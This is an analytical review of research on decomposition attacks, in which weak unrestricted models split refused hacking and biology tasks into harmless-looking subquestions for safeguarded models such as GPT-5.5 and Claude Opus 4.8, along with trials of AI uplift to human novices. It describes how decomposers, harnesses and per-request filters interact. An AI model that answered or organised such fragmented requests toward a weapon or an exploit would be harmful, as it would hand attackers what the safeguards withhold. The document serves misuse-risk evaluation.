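With GPT-5, the improvement was about 5 points, or between two and three questions out of 50, which wouldn't be very persuasive alone. But the trained decomposer also did better with five of the six older models tested. The gains ranged from about 4 points with o1-preview to 17 with o3. The exception was o3-mini, which routinely answered the dangerous questions when asked directly.

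*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* claims that the trained model still lacked the knowledge to answer the dangerous questions. To check this, the researchers removed the strong model and had the untrained Qwen answer all the smaller questions and choose the final answer. They varied only whether the trained or the untrained version wrote the smaller questions. With three smaller questions, the score was 29.6% when the trained version wrote them and 27.6% when the untrained version did. With six, the scores were 31.2% and 29.2%, and with nine, 32.4% and 33.2%. These differences are negligible, since none is larger than the two points that one question out of 50 is worth.

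This supports the claim indirectly, because the trained model only wrote questions in this check. Having it answer the 50 questions without help would have been a more direct test.

Even if the claim is right, a model can know too little to answer a question and still know enough to split it. The training may have taught Qwen to use its background in biology better, or it may have taught the more basic skill of writing questions that make sense by themselves. The safeguarded model sees each question without the others, and a small model can easily leave out something the question needs. Learning to include it would improve the scores even if Qwen understood no better how to break down a dangerous task.

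Either way, the gain doesn't show that a general skill at splitting is enough without some knowledge of the subject.

Accuracy also rose steadily with the number of questions when Mixtral 8x22B was the decomposer and GPT-4.1 gave the answers, but not when Mixtral answered its own questions. So a decomposer may be able to make up for clumsy splitting by asking more questions, provided that the answers come from a knowledgeable source.

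However, asking more questions doesn't make them look harmless. In the paper's hacking examples, some of the questions the untrained Qwen wrote still mention the harmful purpose, and the researchers acknowledge that safeguarded models sometimes refuse the individual questions as well as the full task. Reworr's concern that a weak decomposer might reveal the attacker's intent seems justified.

### Results with larger weak models

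An attacker can use a larger model than Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers also tried four much larger open-weight models on the biology questions. Each model wrote six questions without special training.

| Weak model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

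Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% without help, while the trained 7B model scored 50.6% with help from GPT-5. An attacker who could run the larger model would do better to ask it directly than to have the small one consult GPT-5. For this attacker, uplift has to be measured from the larger model's score without help. GPT-5 added 10 points to Qwen2.5-72B's score and nothing to Qwen3-235B's.

The gains for Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B are larger, but both models refused some of the questions when asked directly, so their scores from direct questioning understate how many they could answer. If an attacker removed the refusals, much of the gain might disappear.

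Gemini 2.5 helped all four models by at least 12 points, so decomposition can still help attackers who have a strong unrestricted model. The researchers also spent less time tuning these attacks, and better-tuned attacks might have produced larger gains.

The table contains little evidence about whether expertise is necessary. Larger weak models finished with higher scores, but they could already answer many of the questions, so their scores may not mean that knowledge makes a better decomposer. Only the 7B model started near chance, so it provides the clearest evidence that a decomposer can get useful help with questions it can't answer, though it still got about half of them wrong.

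### Expertise that came with the test question

In all these experiments, the decomposer started with a task that someone else had already put into technical terms. Such wording can help someone without expertise. Suppose an exam question for boatbuilders is which of four metals to use for the screws that hold oak ribs to cedar planks below the waterline. Someone who has never seen a canoe could ask an adviser how each metal behaves in wet oak and would probably choose correctly.

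Whoever wrote the exam knew that the choice of screws matters, that oak corrodes some metals, and that it matters whether the joint is under water. A beginner with a half-built boat has no particular reason to think about screws, and so doesn't ask which ones to use.

Writing good technical questions takes skill. Jones and colleagues mention that WMDP's roughly 3,500 questions cost $200,000 to collect, or about $57 each. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions for the harder biology test. A decomposer that receives one of these questions still has to break it into smaller ones, but much of the initial work of identifying the subproblems has been done, because the question already contains the right terms and identifies the detail that matters.

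The answer options, which a real task would not come with, help even more. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, Qwen saw the options both when it wrote the smaller questions and when it combined the answers. It could ask about each option in turn, without thinking of the possibilities itself. The options also provide a crude check, because an answer that fits none of them is probably wrong or irrelevant.

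The programming experiments had no answer options, but their tasks were just as specific. Each flawed-program task came with an explanation of the flaw, and the hacking tasks described the target and what the script should do, all of which an attacker would normally have to find out.

| Experiment | Who did the splitting | What came with the task | What the researchers graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, flawed programs | The researchers, with one split for all 300 tasks | A detailed exercise and an explanation of the flaw | Whether GPT-4 judged that the program worked and had the flaw |
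| Jones and colleagues, hacking scripts | The weak model, such as Mixtral 8x7B | A detailed description of the target and the script | Whether GPT-4 judged that the script did its job |
| Glukhov and colleagues, biology and chemistry | Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B | A technical multiple-choice question and worked examples of splitting | The rise in the probability given to the correct option |
| *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, biology | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training, and four larger models | A technical multiple-choice question with its options | Whether the final choice matched the answer that strong models had agreed on |

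A fairer test of the expertise objection would give the decomposer a goal in a beginner's own words, with no options, and leave it to work out which technical questions to ask. None of these experiments did this. Some decomposers might do well, since a model trained on a wide range of text could probably turn a vague goal into a list of topics.

### An answered question is not a finished weapon

The results also fall far short of a completed task. For a biology question, the decomposer uses a handful of answers to pick one multiple-choice option, which doesn't have to fit with its answers to other questions or work in a laboratory. The programming tasks come closer because an attacker could use a script, but each was a single file.

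Small error rates also add up over a long task. Suppose a plan needs ten answers and fails if any of them is wrong. A decomposer that gets each answer right 50.6% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right about once in 900 attempts. At 78%, the score of Qwen2.5-72B with GPT-5, it would succeed about once in 12 attempts. This calculation overstates the difficulty in one way, because attackers can test some answers and try again. But they have to notice which answers are wrong, and a multiple-choice score doesn't show whether a decomposer can do that, since the researchers used an answer key to find the mistakes.

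### Weak models as stand-ins for beginners

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* suggests that an unrestricted model can serve as a cheap but imperfect substitute for a person without expertise. Experiments that use this substitute may overstate or understate how well a beginner would start. They may overstate it because even a small language model can use the vocabulary of almost every field and write a dozen well-formed questions in seconds, which most beginners can't do.

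These experiments may also understate how well a beginner would do. Qwen wrote all its questions before it saw any answers, so it couldn't follow up on an unclear answer. A person could do that, and could also check the answers against a textbook.

Experiments with stronger decomposers are also hard to compare with an attack by a beginner, because the decomposer's own knowledge may be the reason it succeeds. In *DecompBench* (2026), GPT-4o split the tasks, and it knows far more than a beginner about nearly every technical subject. A 2026 study of attacks spread over several sessions has the same limitation. Where the knowledge comes from may not matter to an attacker who can use a capable model to split the task, but the model has to be willing to do it.

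An earlier version of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* described the attacker as having "moderate domain expertise". Such an attacker fits the experiment better than a beginner does, because someone with moderate expertise could write a precise technical question without knowing the answer. The researchers put Qwen in roughly that position by giving it the question.

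## Tests on whole hacking and biology tasks

In September 2026, Russinovich and colleagues tested whole tasks instead of single questions. They took hacking tasks that a small unrestricted model had failed, let that model consult a safeguarded one, and counted how many tasks it could then finish.

To finish one of the hacking tasks, a model has to explore unfamiliar code, run commands, notice what went wrong and produce something that works. This covers all five of a decomposer's jobs, because carrying out the result in software just means running it. The biology tasks ended with a written plan, so they provide much weaker evidence.

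### How the hacking comparison works

The decomposers were four open-weight models that no longer refused requests: Google's Gemma-4-31B and Gemma-4-12B, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The number before the "B" in each name is roughly the model's size in billions of weights. The safeguarded models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

A decomposer worked in up to 15 or 20 rounds, depending on the test. In each round it read its notes, could consult the safeguarded model, and then ran a command or submitted an answer. The safeguarded model saw only the current request, with no record of earlier ones.

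To separate the effect of consultation from what the small model could do alone, the researchers counted a task only if it met three conditions:

1. The strong model solved it when they gave it the whole task directly.
2. The same strong model refused it once they added a strict written policy against helping with attacks.
3. The small model failed it in the same harness with nobody to consult.

Each model got up to three tries at a task, and one success was enough. The researchers fixed the list of qualifying tasks before they switched consultation on, and then measured:

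uplift = tasks solved with consultation / tasks that met all three conditions

The hacking tasks came from two public collections. CyBench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player breaks into a practice system and recovers a hidden piece of text. BountyBench uses real software projects in which someone has found a security flaw. The model has to write an attack that works on the flawed version and fails after the official fix. A program can grade the tasks in both collections, and each had 43 usable ones.

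For example, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks when asked directly. Gemma-4-31B failed 14 of those 32 when working alone in the harness, so its uplift with GPT-5.5 is measured as a share of those 14 tasks. A weaker decomposer fails more tasks alone, so its uplift is measured on a larger set that includes easier tasks. For Gemma-4-12B, that set had 21 tasks.

### How many tasks the small models recovered

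| Small model | CyBench with GPT-5.5 | CyBench with Opus 4.8 | BountyBench with GPT-5.5 | BountyBench with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

Gemma-4-31B's CyBench results are good evidence that a model can split up and finish a whole hacking task that it couldn't finish alone. The table also shows that success depends a lot on which model does the splitting, since Gemma-4-12B gained far less with the same harness and advisers.

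The difference between the two Gemma models is larger than it looks. All 14 tasks on Gemma-4-31B's list with GPT-5.5 were also on Gemma-4-12B's list, and the larger model recovered eight of them while the smaller one recovered none. With Opus, the larger model recovered seven of nine and the smaller one again recovered none. The few tasks that Gemma-4-12B did recover were ones Gemma-4-31B could already do without help.

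Changing the adviser usually mattered less. Muse-Glimmer recovered the same six CyBench tasks with either adviser. Eight CyBench tasks appeared on both of Gemma-4-31B's lists, and it solved five of them with GPT-5.5 and seven with Opus. The percentages are higher with Opus partly because its lists are shorter. Opus solved fewer tasks directly, so fewer could qualify.

BountyBench was harder for all the models. Gemma-4-31B solved 14 of the 43 tasks with the harness alone, and GPT-5.5's help brought the total to at least 17, still below the 23 that GPT-5.5 solved directly. Opus solved only 14 directly, the same number as Gemma with the harness alone, so its help could add little. Opus's own safeguards remained on, which may partly explain its low score.

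Qwen3.6-27B also solved 14 BountyBench tasks alone, but it recovered none with GPT-5.5 and one with Opus. Russinovich and colleagues conclude that two models with the same unaided score can differ in how well they use advice. This is plausible, but a difference of three out of nine versus none out of nine would appear by chance about one time in five. The comparison between the two Gemma models is much stronger evidence.

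Consultation rarely helped with the CyBench tasks rated "hard". Of the four decomposers, only Muse-Glimmer recovered any of them, and it recovered one. However, 19 of the 43 tasks have no difficulty rating, including five of the eight that Gemma-4-31B recovered with GPT-5.5.

### Two models with the same adviser

The paper examines one BountyBench task closely. Gemma-4-31B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, which are about the same size, both failed it alone. Gemma solved it on its recorded try with GPT-5.5 as a consultant, and again with Opus. Muse failed all six of its tries, three with each consultant.

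Gemma first read how the grader would judge its work and found the relevant code itself. It then consulted three times over 11 rounds. It tested the first answer, ran into a new obstacle, and asked about that. Its last question was about combining the tested pieces.

Muse consulted Opus far more often, making 18, 21 and 27 requests in its three tries with Opus. Opus refused 19 of these 66 requests. Muse also kept asking Opus to read files that only Muse could open, and asked again for facts it had already received.

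The main difference was that Gemma tested what it received and kept track of what it had established. Russinovich and colleagues say that consultation amplifies the decomposer's ability without replacing it, because the consultant could supply a missing piece but the decomposer had to identify which piece was missing. They caution that Gemma and Muse also differ in their training, so the case doesn't show that any one feature of the models caused the outcome.

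This result is mixed for the expertise objection. It supports the premise that somebody has to judge and integrate the answers, but the habits Muse lacked in this case are not protected knowledge. Any careful programmer tests one change at a time and writes down what worked.

Gemma-4-31B already had some hacking ability. It had solved 14 of the 23 BountyBench tasks that GPT-5.5 could do, while Muse had solved at most one. So Gemma may have used advice better because it was more methodical, because it knew more about security, or both. Testing a model that handled long tasks well but knew little about security would help separate these explanations, but none of the four decomposers clearly fits that description.

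### Reasons for caution about the hacking scores

The refusals in this experiment came from a policy the researchers added. With only its own safeguards, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the CyBench tasks, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to split those up. The added policy stands in for a developer's refusal of a real attack. It also applied to every consultation, which should have made consulting harder. But Russinovich and colleagues say the policy can't substitute for testing each company's actual safeguards.

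BountyBench also gives the model a report of the flaw, so the decomposer doesn't have to discover it. This is realistic for an attacker who exploits flaws that others have described, but not for one who has to find a new flaw, which can take more skill than any other part of the task. As with the multiple-choice questions, an expert had already partly identified the problem.

The harness also contained expertise. It kept the decomposer's notes in order, interrupted the decomposer when it repeated itself, and instructed it to consult about one obstacle at a time and check the replies. The harness contained no solutions to particular tasks, and the small model had the same harness with and without consultation, so the harness alone can't explain the gains. But the researchers had worked out a method that a beginner would have to invent. A beginner who copied the harness could skip that work,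 which is one reason the researchers are not releasing theirs publicly.

Luck could account for some of the recovered tasks. If a small model has a one-in-five chance of solving a certain task on each try, it will fail three times in a row about half the time, which puts the task on the list. Given three more tries without help, it will succeed at least once about half the time. Running the small model alone again on the listed tasks would measure this effect, but the paper reports no such repeat.

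Still, luck probably explains only a minority of Gemma-4-31B's gains on CyBench. Gemma recovered five of the shared tasks with GPT-5.5, and it solved all five again with Opus. Luck is harder to rule out on BountyBench, where Gemma gained only three tasks with GPT-5.5, although it also recovered two of those three with Opus.

The lists are also very short. If the tasks were a random sample of similar ones, 8 out of 14 would be compatible with a true rate of about 33% to 79%, 3 out of 9 with about 12% to 65%, and 2 out of 3 with about 21% to 94%. The study shows that consultation can produce a large gain for a suitable decomposer, but it gives only a rough idea of how often it does.

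### Written plans in biology

The researchers couldn't use the same three conditions for biology. GPT-5.5's filters blocked nearly all direct requests, so nobody could establish what the model could do without the filters. Also, no program could check the answers by running them.

The researchers instead worked with an expert on biological risks, who designed a hypothetical attack with eight steps and wrote a scoring rubric for each step. Gemma-4-31B was the only decomposer. There were five requests for each step, and it answered each request five times, for a total of 200 answers in each condition. Grok-4.3, a model from xAI, scored every answer out of 100 against the rubric. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 also served as the consultants.

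| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 62.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B in the harness | 75.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B in the harness, consulting GPT-5.5 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B in the harness, consulting Grok-4.3 | 83.1 |
| Grok-4.3, asked directly | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.5, asked directly | about 0 |

The two strong models scored badly when asked directly because they usually refused or their filters blocked the request. An attacker making this kind of request would therefore have got better answers from the small unrestricted model than by asking either strong model directly. Most of the final score was also there before any consultation.

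The harness added 13.0 points and the safeguarded model added 7.8. This comparison slightly understates the safeguarded model's contribution, because scores have less room to rise as they approach 100. Gemma was 37.7 points short of 100. The harness made up 13.0 of those points, and consultation made up 7.8 of the remaining 24.7, so each closed about a third of the gap. The gain from consultation is also too large to be noise, since the margin of error is about 5 points even if only the 40 different requests count as independent data.

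The contents of the harness are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply these scores to beginners. Besides instructions for splitting up the task, it included context from the expert's rubric. Russinovich and colleagues attribute the 13.0 points to the harness itself, since it added no knowledge from a strong model. But the rubric context did add some knowledge from a human expert. A beginner would learn from it what matters in an answer, and so what to ask about.

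The 13.0 points therefore reflect at least two things that no condition in the study separates. Gemma may have organised its work better, and it also had more information about the grading criteria. The 7.8 points are also hard to interpret, because they measure what consultation adds for a decomposer that already has guidance from an expert. A decomposer without that guidance might gain less, because it wouldn't know which questions to ask, or more, because it would have more to learn.

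The researchers also required at least ten successful consultations for each answer. This makes the conditions easier to compare, but it means the results don't show whether Gemma would have recognised by itself that it needed help.

The scores may be unreliable. Grok-4.3 graded some answers that it had helped to write. It didn't obviously favour them, since the average was the same when GPT-5.5 was the consultant. But a mistake that the models share would go unnoticed, as with the answer key for the multiple-choice biology test. Grok may also give marks for detail and confidence. The expert analysed the final answers, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't remove the grader's possible bias.

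Russinovich and colleagues say the scores measure the quality of the text and not operational success, which would depend on what people could do in a laboratory. A score of 83 does not mean that a plan has an 83% chance of working, since a single error could ruin it.

### Where consultation added least

Consultation helped most with steps that overlap with ordinary biological research and tended to help least with later steps, where a request is more likely to reveal a harmful purpose. GPT-5.5's filters also blocked more requests on the steps where consultation helped little. One would expect this pattern if safeguards that judge one request at a time work well against questions with no innocent version.

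The filters can't be the whole explanation, because Grok-4.3 has no strict biology filter and added about as little on the later steps as GPT-5.5 did. Grok was working under the researchers' added policy, so it may have refused or given only general answers. The strong models may also have had little relevant knowledge about those steps that Gemma lacked. They also added little on one of the early steps, because Gemma already scored close to the maximum in the harness.

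If refusals do explain most of the pattern, a developer may be able to make decomposition less useful by withholding help only on the parts of a task that have few legitimate uses. A decomposer could still get help with everything else, but it would need another source for the missing parts, such as its own knowledge. Gemma already had a fair amount of that knowledge in this experiment, scoring 62.3 without any help.

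### Would a capable decomposer still need help?

These results suggest another reason to worry less about decomposition. If only a fairly capable model can make good use of a safeguarded one, that model may already be able to answer many of the questions without help, and the next open-weight model may be able to answer the rest. Decomposition would then matter only for a short time, and the larger danger would be the open-weight models themselves.

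The two Gemma models help show when this is right. The number of extra tasks a decomposer solves is the number it can't do alone multiplied by the share of those it solves with help. On CyBench, Gemma-4-12B couldn't do 21 tasks alone and solved about 10% of them with GPT-5.5's help, a gain of two. Gemma-4-31B had only 14 such tasks but solved 57% of them, a gain of eight. A model that could already do everything GPT-5.5 can do would gain nothing, because it would have no tasks left that GPT-5.5 could help with.

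So the gain from consulting seems to rise with the decomposer's ability at first and must eventually fall, but this study doesn't show where it peaks. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that larger decomposers might gain even more than Gemma-4-31B, but leave testing this to later work. In the multiple-choice biology experiments, one larger open-weight model had already stopped gaining from GPT-5, though it still gained from Gemini 2.5.

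Much depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's general index of ability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag in hacking looks somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. It matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but only one from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks.

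The larger gap on long attacks matters because a decomposer needs to keep a long task on track. AISI calls this gap weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulations. AISI also can't tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a plan. If they couldn't sustain a plan, open-weight models may be furthest behind in the ability that limited the decomposers in Microsoft's study.

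The lag may also have stopped shrinking. Lee and Barry (2026) give a newer estimate for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. But they used a different index from AISI's, so the two estimates aren't strictly comparable.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the two consultants in the hacking study. On difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, Opus 4.8 solved 48% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On olympiad-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and the other two each scored about 79%. An attacker with GLM-5.2 would therefore have had a lot to gain from GPT-5.5's knowledge of hacking, but probably much less from its general knowledge of science.

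That comparison shouldn't be extended to weapons. Olympiad questions don't test the specialised knowledge a biological attack would need, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

Some open-weight models can already do whole hacking tasks by themselves. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on a widely used program for about $1,000 each. An attacker may not need to consult a safeguarded model for tasks like that. Open-weight models still lag behind the leading models on harder tasks. The Decoder reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by the British and American institutes, but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on hacking.

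These estimates are for the best open-weight models, which are much larger than Gemma-4-31B and need expensive computers to run. An attacker can rent such computers, but one who relies on an ordinary machine has to wait longer for a comparable model, so decomposition would stay useful to that attacker for longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

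A steady lag also doesn't mean the gap is about to close, because closed models keep improving too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a well-defended simulated company network that AISI built. With their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An open-weight model that caught up with GPT-5.6 Sol would still lack the ability that let the newer models succeed.

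Whether a few months matter depends on the task. If the task stays the same, an attacker who can wait will eventually have an open-weight model that can provide the answers, so decomposition only lets them attack sooner. Hacking changes faster because defenders keep fixing flaws, and a method that works now may be useless in six months. Hackers therefore benefit from getting the newest abilities early, and each new closed model renews that advantage.

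AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before everyone can use the same abilities without safeguards. Gemma-4-31B's results suggest that some attackers could use part of those abilities before the lag ends. Once it ends, the expertise objection matters much less for hacking, because attackers don't have to split up a task that an unrestricted model will do whole.

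## Trials with human beginners

In the experiments described so far, a small model stood in for the beginner. Several research groups have recruited actual beginners, given some of them an AI model, and measured how much further those people got than the rest. These trials can show what tests on models can't, such as whether a person notices a wrong answer, gives up, or spoils a sample while handling it.

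None of these trials was designed to test whether beginners can split up a task that a model refuses. In most, participants could put their whole question to a model that had its safeguards off or had little reason to refuse. The results are therefore mainly about beginners who get full help, and any conclusion about those who get help only with fragments of a task requires further inference.

### From full help to fragments

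A beginner whose model answers everything can get any answer that an attacker could get by splitting the task into narrow, harmless questions for the same model. If beginners fail with this unrestricted help, they will probably also fail when the model answers only the harmless questions.

Beginners who fail at a task when they can ask a model anything would probably also fail if they had to split the task up, but this isn't certain because people don't always make good use of what they have. A beginner who can ask anything may paste in the whole problem and accept the reply, while one who has to break the problem down might understand it better. An expert could also write software that sends the model better questions than the beginner would ask. A failed trial therefore sets a rough limit for that kind of person using that model in that way, and the limit may move if the person, the model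 or the method changes.

If beginners succeed with full help, it doesn't follow that someone who splits up the task would also succeed. The beginners may be succeeding because their adviser knows the goal, and someone who splits up the task has to work without such an adviser. An adviser who had known about the canoe, for example, could have warned its builder to dry the ribs before gluing.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

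The best evidence that full help can still not be enough comes from a trial in a physical laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 beginners to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off and the materials were harmless, so the models were unlikely to refuse. Everyone got four hours of training in how to use a model, then up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully stocked laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

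The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The researchers had already divided the project into five tasks, which is part of a decomposer's job, but they described each task only by its goal. Participants had to work out the steps, pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and find out why something had failed. They didn't have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one working process. A real project would also require all of that, so the completion rates probably overstate what these beginners could have done from scratch.

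The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping living cells healthy and growing), 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the workflow.

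In another task, the models often gave wrong details about the materials, and the beginners didn't compensate for these errors. Beginners with access to models sent in their first order sooner than those without, but they were no more likely to order the right things.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. This is close to the expertise objection, though nobody in the trial had to hide anything from the model. Consistent with this explanation, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and their belief that the models were helping fell over the eight weeks. But the trial can't separate the effects of poor questions from those of poor manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of what they lacked was easier to learn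 by watching than by reading.

### What an interval that includes 1 allows

So few people finished that the main comparison has little statistical power. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from the observed 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

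They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks afterwards in a single statistical model, and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. If 20 out of 100 beginners would complete a task with the internet alone, the central estimate is that about 28 would complete it with AI, with an interval from about 15 to about 52. The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly lowering the success rate, making no difference, or more than doubling it. These possibilities aren't equally likely, since the estimated probability of at least some benefit is about 85%. It would be a mistake to report the trial as showing that AI doesn't help beginners in a laboratory, or to quote the 1.4 as an established figure.

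But for decomposition, the absolute success rate matters more than the ratio. For all three core tasks together, the ratio estimated with the same statistical model was 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by even that upper limit gives only about 16%. The trial is weak evidence about whether the AI models helped, but fairly good evidence that most such beginners would have failed even with full help. Most would very likely also have failed with only fragments from the same AI models.

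That may do little to reassure someone who worries about rare attackers, because an increase from 7 successes in 100 to 16 would matter a great deal if many people tried. The result is also dated, because most participants did their work before GPT-5 came out and newer models have since replaced every model in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

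Anthropic ran a much smaller laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude did no better than people with only the internet, but that both groups did surprisingly well. The pilot was too small to settle anything, but it is a reminder that a trial can find no uplift when the task is too easy as well as when it is too hard.

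### Biology questions on a computer

Models made a much larger difference on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 novices, defined as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered written questions both with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each of these usually did one long task, either with or without models.

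The comparison group could search the web but not use AI. The other group could choose from models including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which was added partway through. Participants had between 1.5 and 13 hours, depending on the task.

The paper's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. This figure is an odds ratio, so it compares right answers per wrong answer, not the share of answers that are right. At 5% accuracy, there is one right answer for every 19 wrong ones. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which is 3.6 times as high. The paper's adjusted figures are about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a big improvement that still leaves more than four in five answers wrong.

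Novices with models outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about practical work with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. The exception was a test of molecular biology methods, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

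The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the same tests. The experts might have scored higher with as much time, but how much higher is unknown.

Models didn't help at all on one test, a long virology design exercise. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, too small a gap to mean much. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because everyone received the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, much of the benefit on the other tests may have come from finding the relevant knowledge. The exercise was the closest thing in the study to a whole project, but the researchers had already split it into six ordered parts, so participants didn't have to divide up the work themselves.

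### Did the beginners split anything up?

Participants with models mostly asked them for answers. Zhang and colleagues had a language model label the participants' written notes for 21 kinds of behaviour, such as checking a model's output or asking for an explanation. About 80% of the records from people with models mention asking for a direct answer, which could mean just pasting in the question. No label covers dividing a problem into parts or spreading the parts over several models.

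Some participants did break problems down in the ordinary way. One wrote that a question wasn't too difficult once they divided it into smaller pieces. But that question already contained three questions, and nothing suggests that the participant was trying to get around a refusal.

The study is more informative about how well novices judge answers. Novices with models were less overconfident than those without, but when they said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time. Doubt about which of several models to believe also appears in about half the records. The best model alone often beat novices with models, and Zhang and colleagues think this may be partly because the novices relied on the models too little. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly double the assisted novices' score.

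This suggests that beginners are poor at picking out the good answers, as the expertise objection claims. But it also suggests that an attacker who splits up a task might do better by taking the beginner out of the process and letting a model judge the answers, as Microsoft's researchers did in the hacking study. That would help only with work that a model can finish on its own.

The study's other well-known finding is that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty with safeguards. Scale Labs, part of the company that led the study, describes this as "indicating no meaningful barriers". The researchers measured something weaker. A labelling model looked for complaints about safety filters in notes that people wrote after each task, and 89.6% is the share with no such complaint. The suggested topics for those notes included moments when a model was unhelpful or frustrating, but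 not safeguards specifically. The percentages also fit 77 records rather than the study's 57 people, so a "participant" here is probably something like one person on one set of tasks.

Another label in the same analysis, "LLM refusal", appears in about 25% of the records from people with models and 22% of those from people without them. The second group could not have received refusals, so either the label means something other than its name suggests or the labelling was unreliable.

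Most of the questions were also about troubleshooting and general methods, which a safeguarded model has little reason to refuse. The virology design exercise was different, and two of the four models that the researchers tested on it alone refused most or all of the requests. The low rate of complaints is therefore evidence that beginners could get a lot of advanced biology from safeguarded models by asking for it, but not that they could get refused material by splitting it up.

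### Written plans for an attack

Anthropic has run several trials in which participants planned an attack, which is closer to a whole task than answering an exam question. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

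According to Anthropic, people who had Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than people who had only the internet. A review table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 2.53 times the internet-only group's for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models date from May 2025. The trials may have been very small, since Zhang and colleagues say earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

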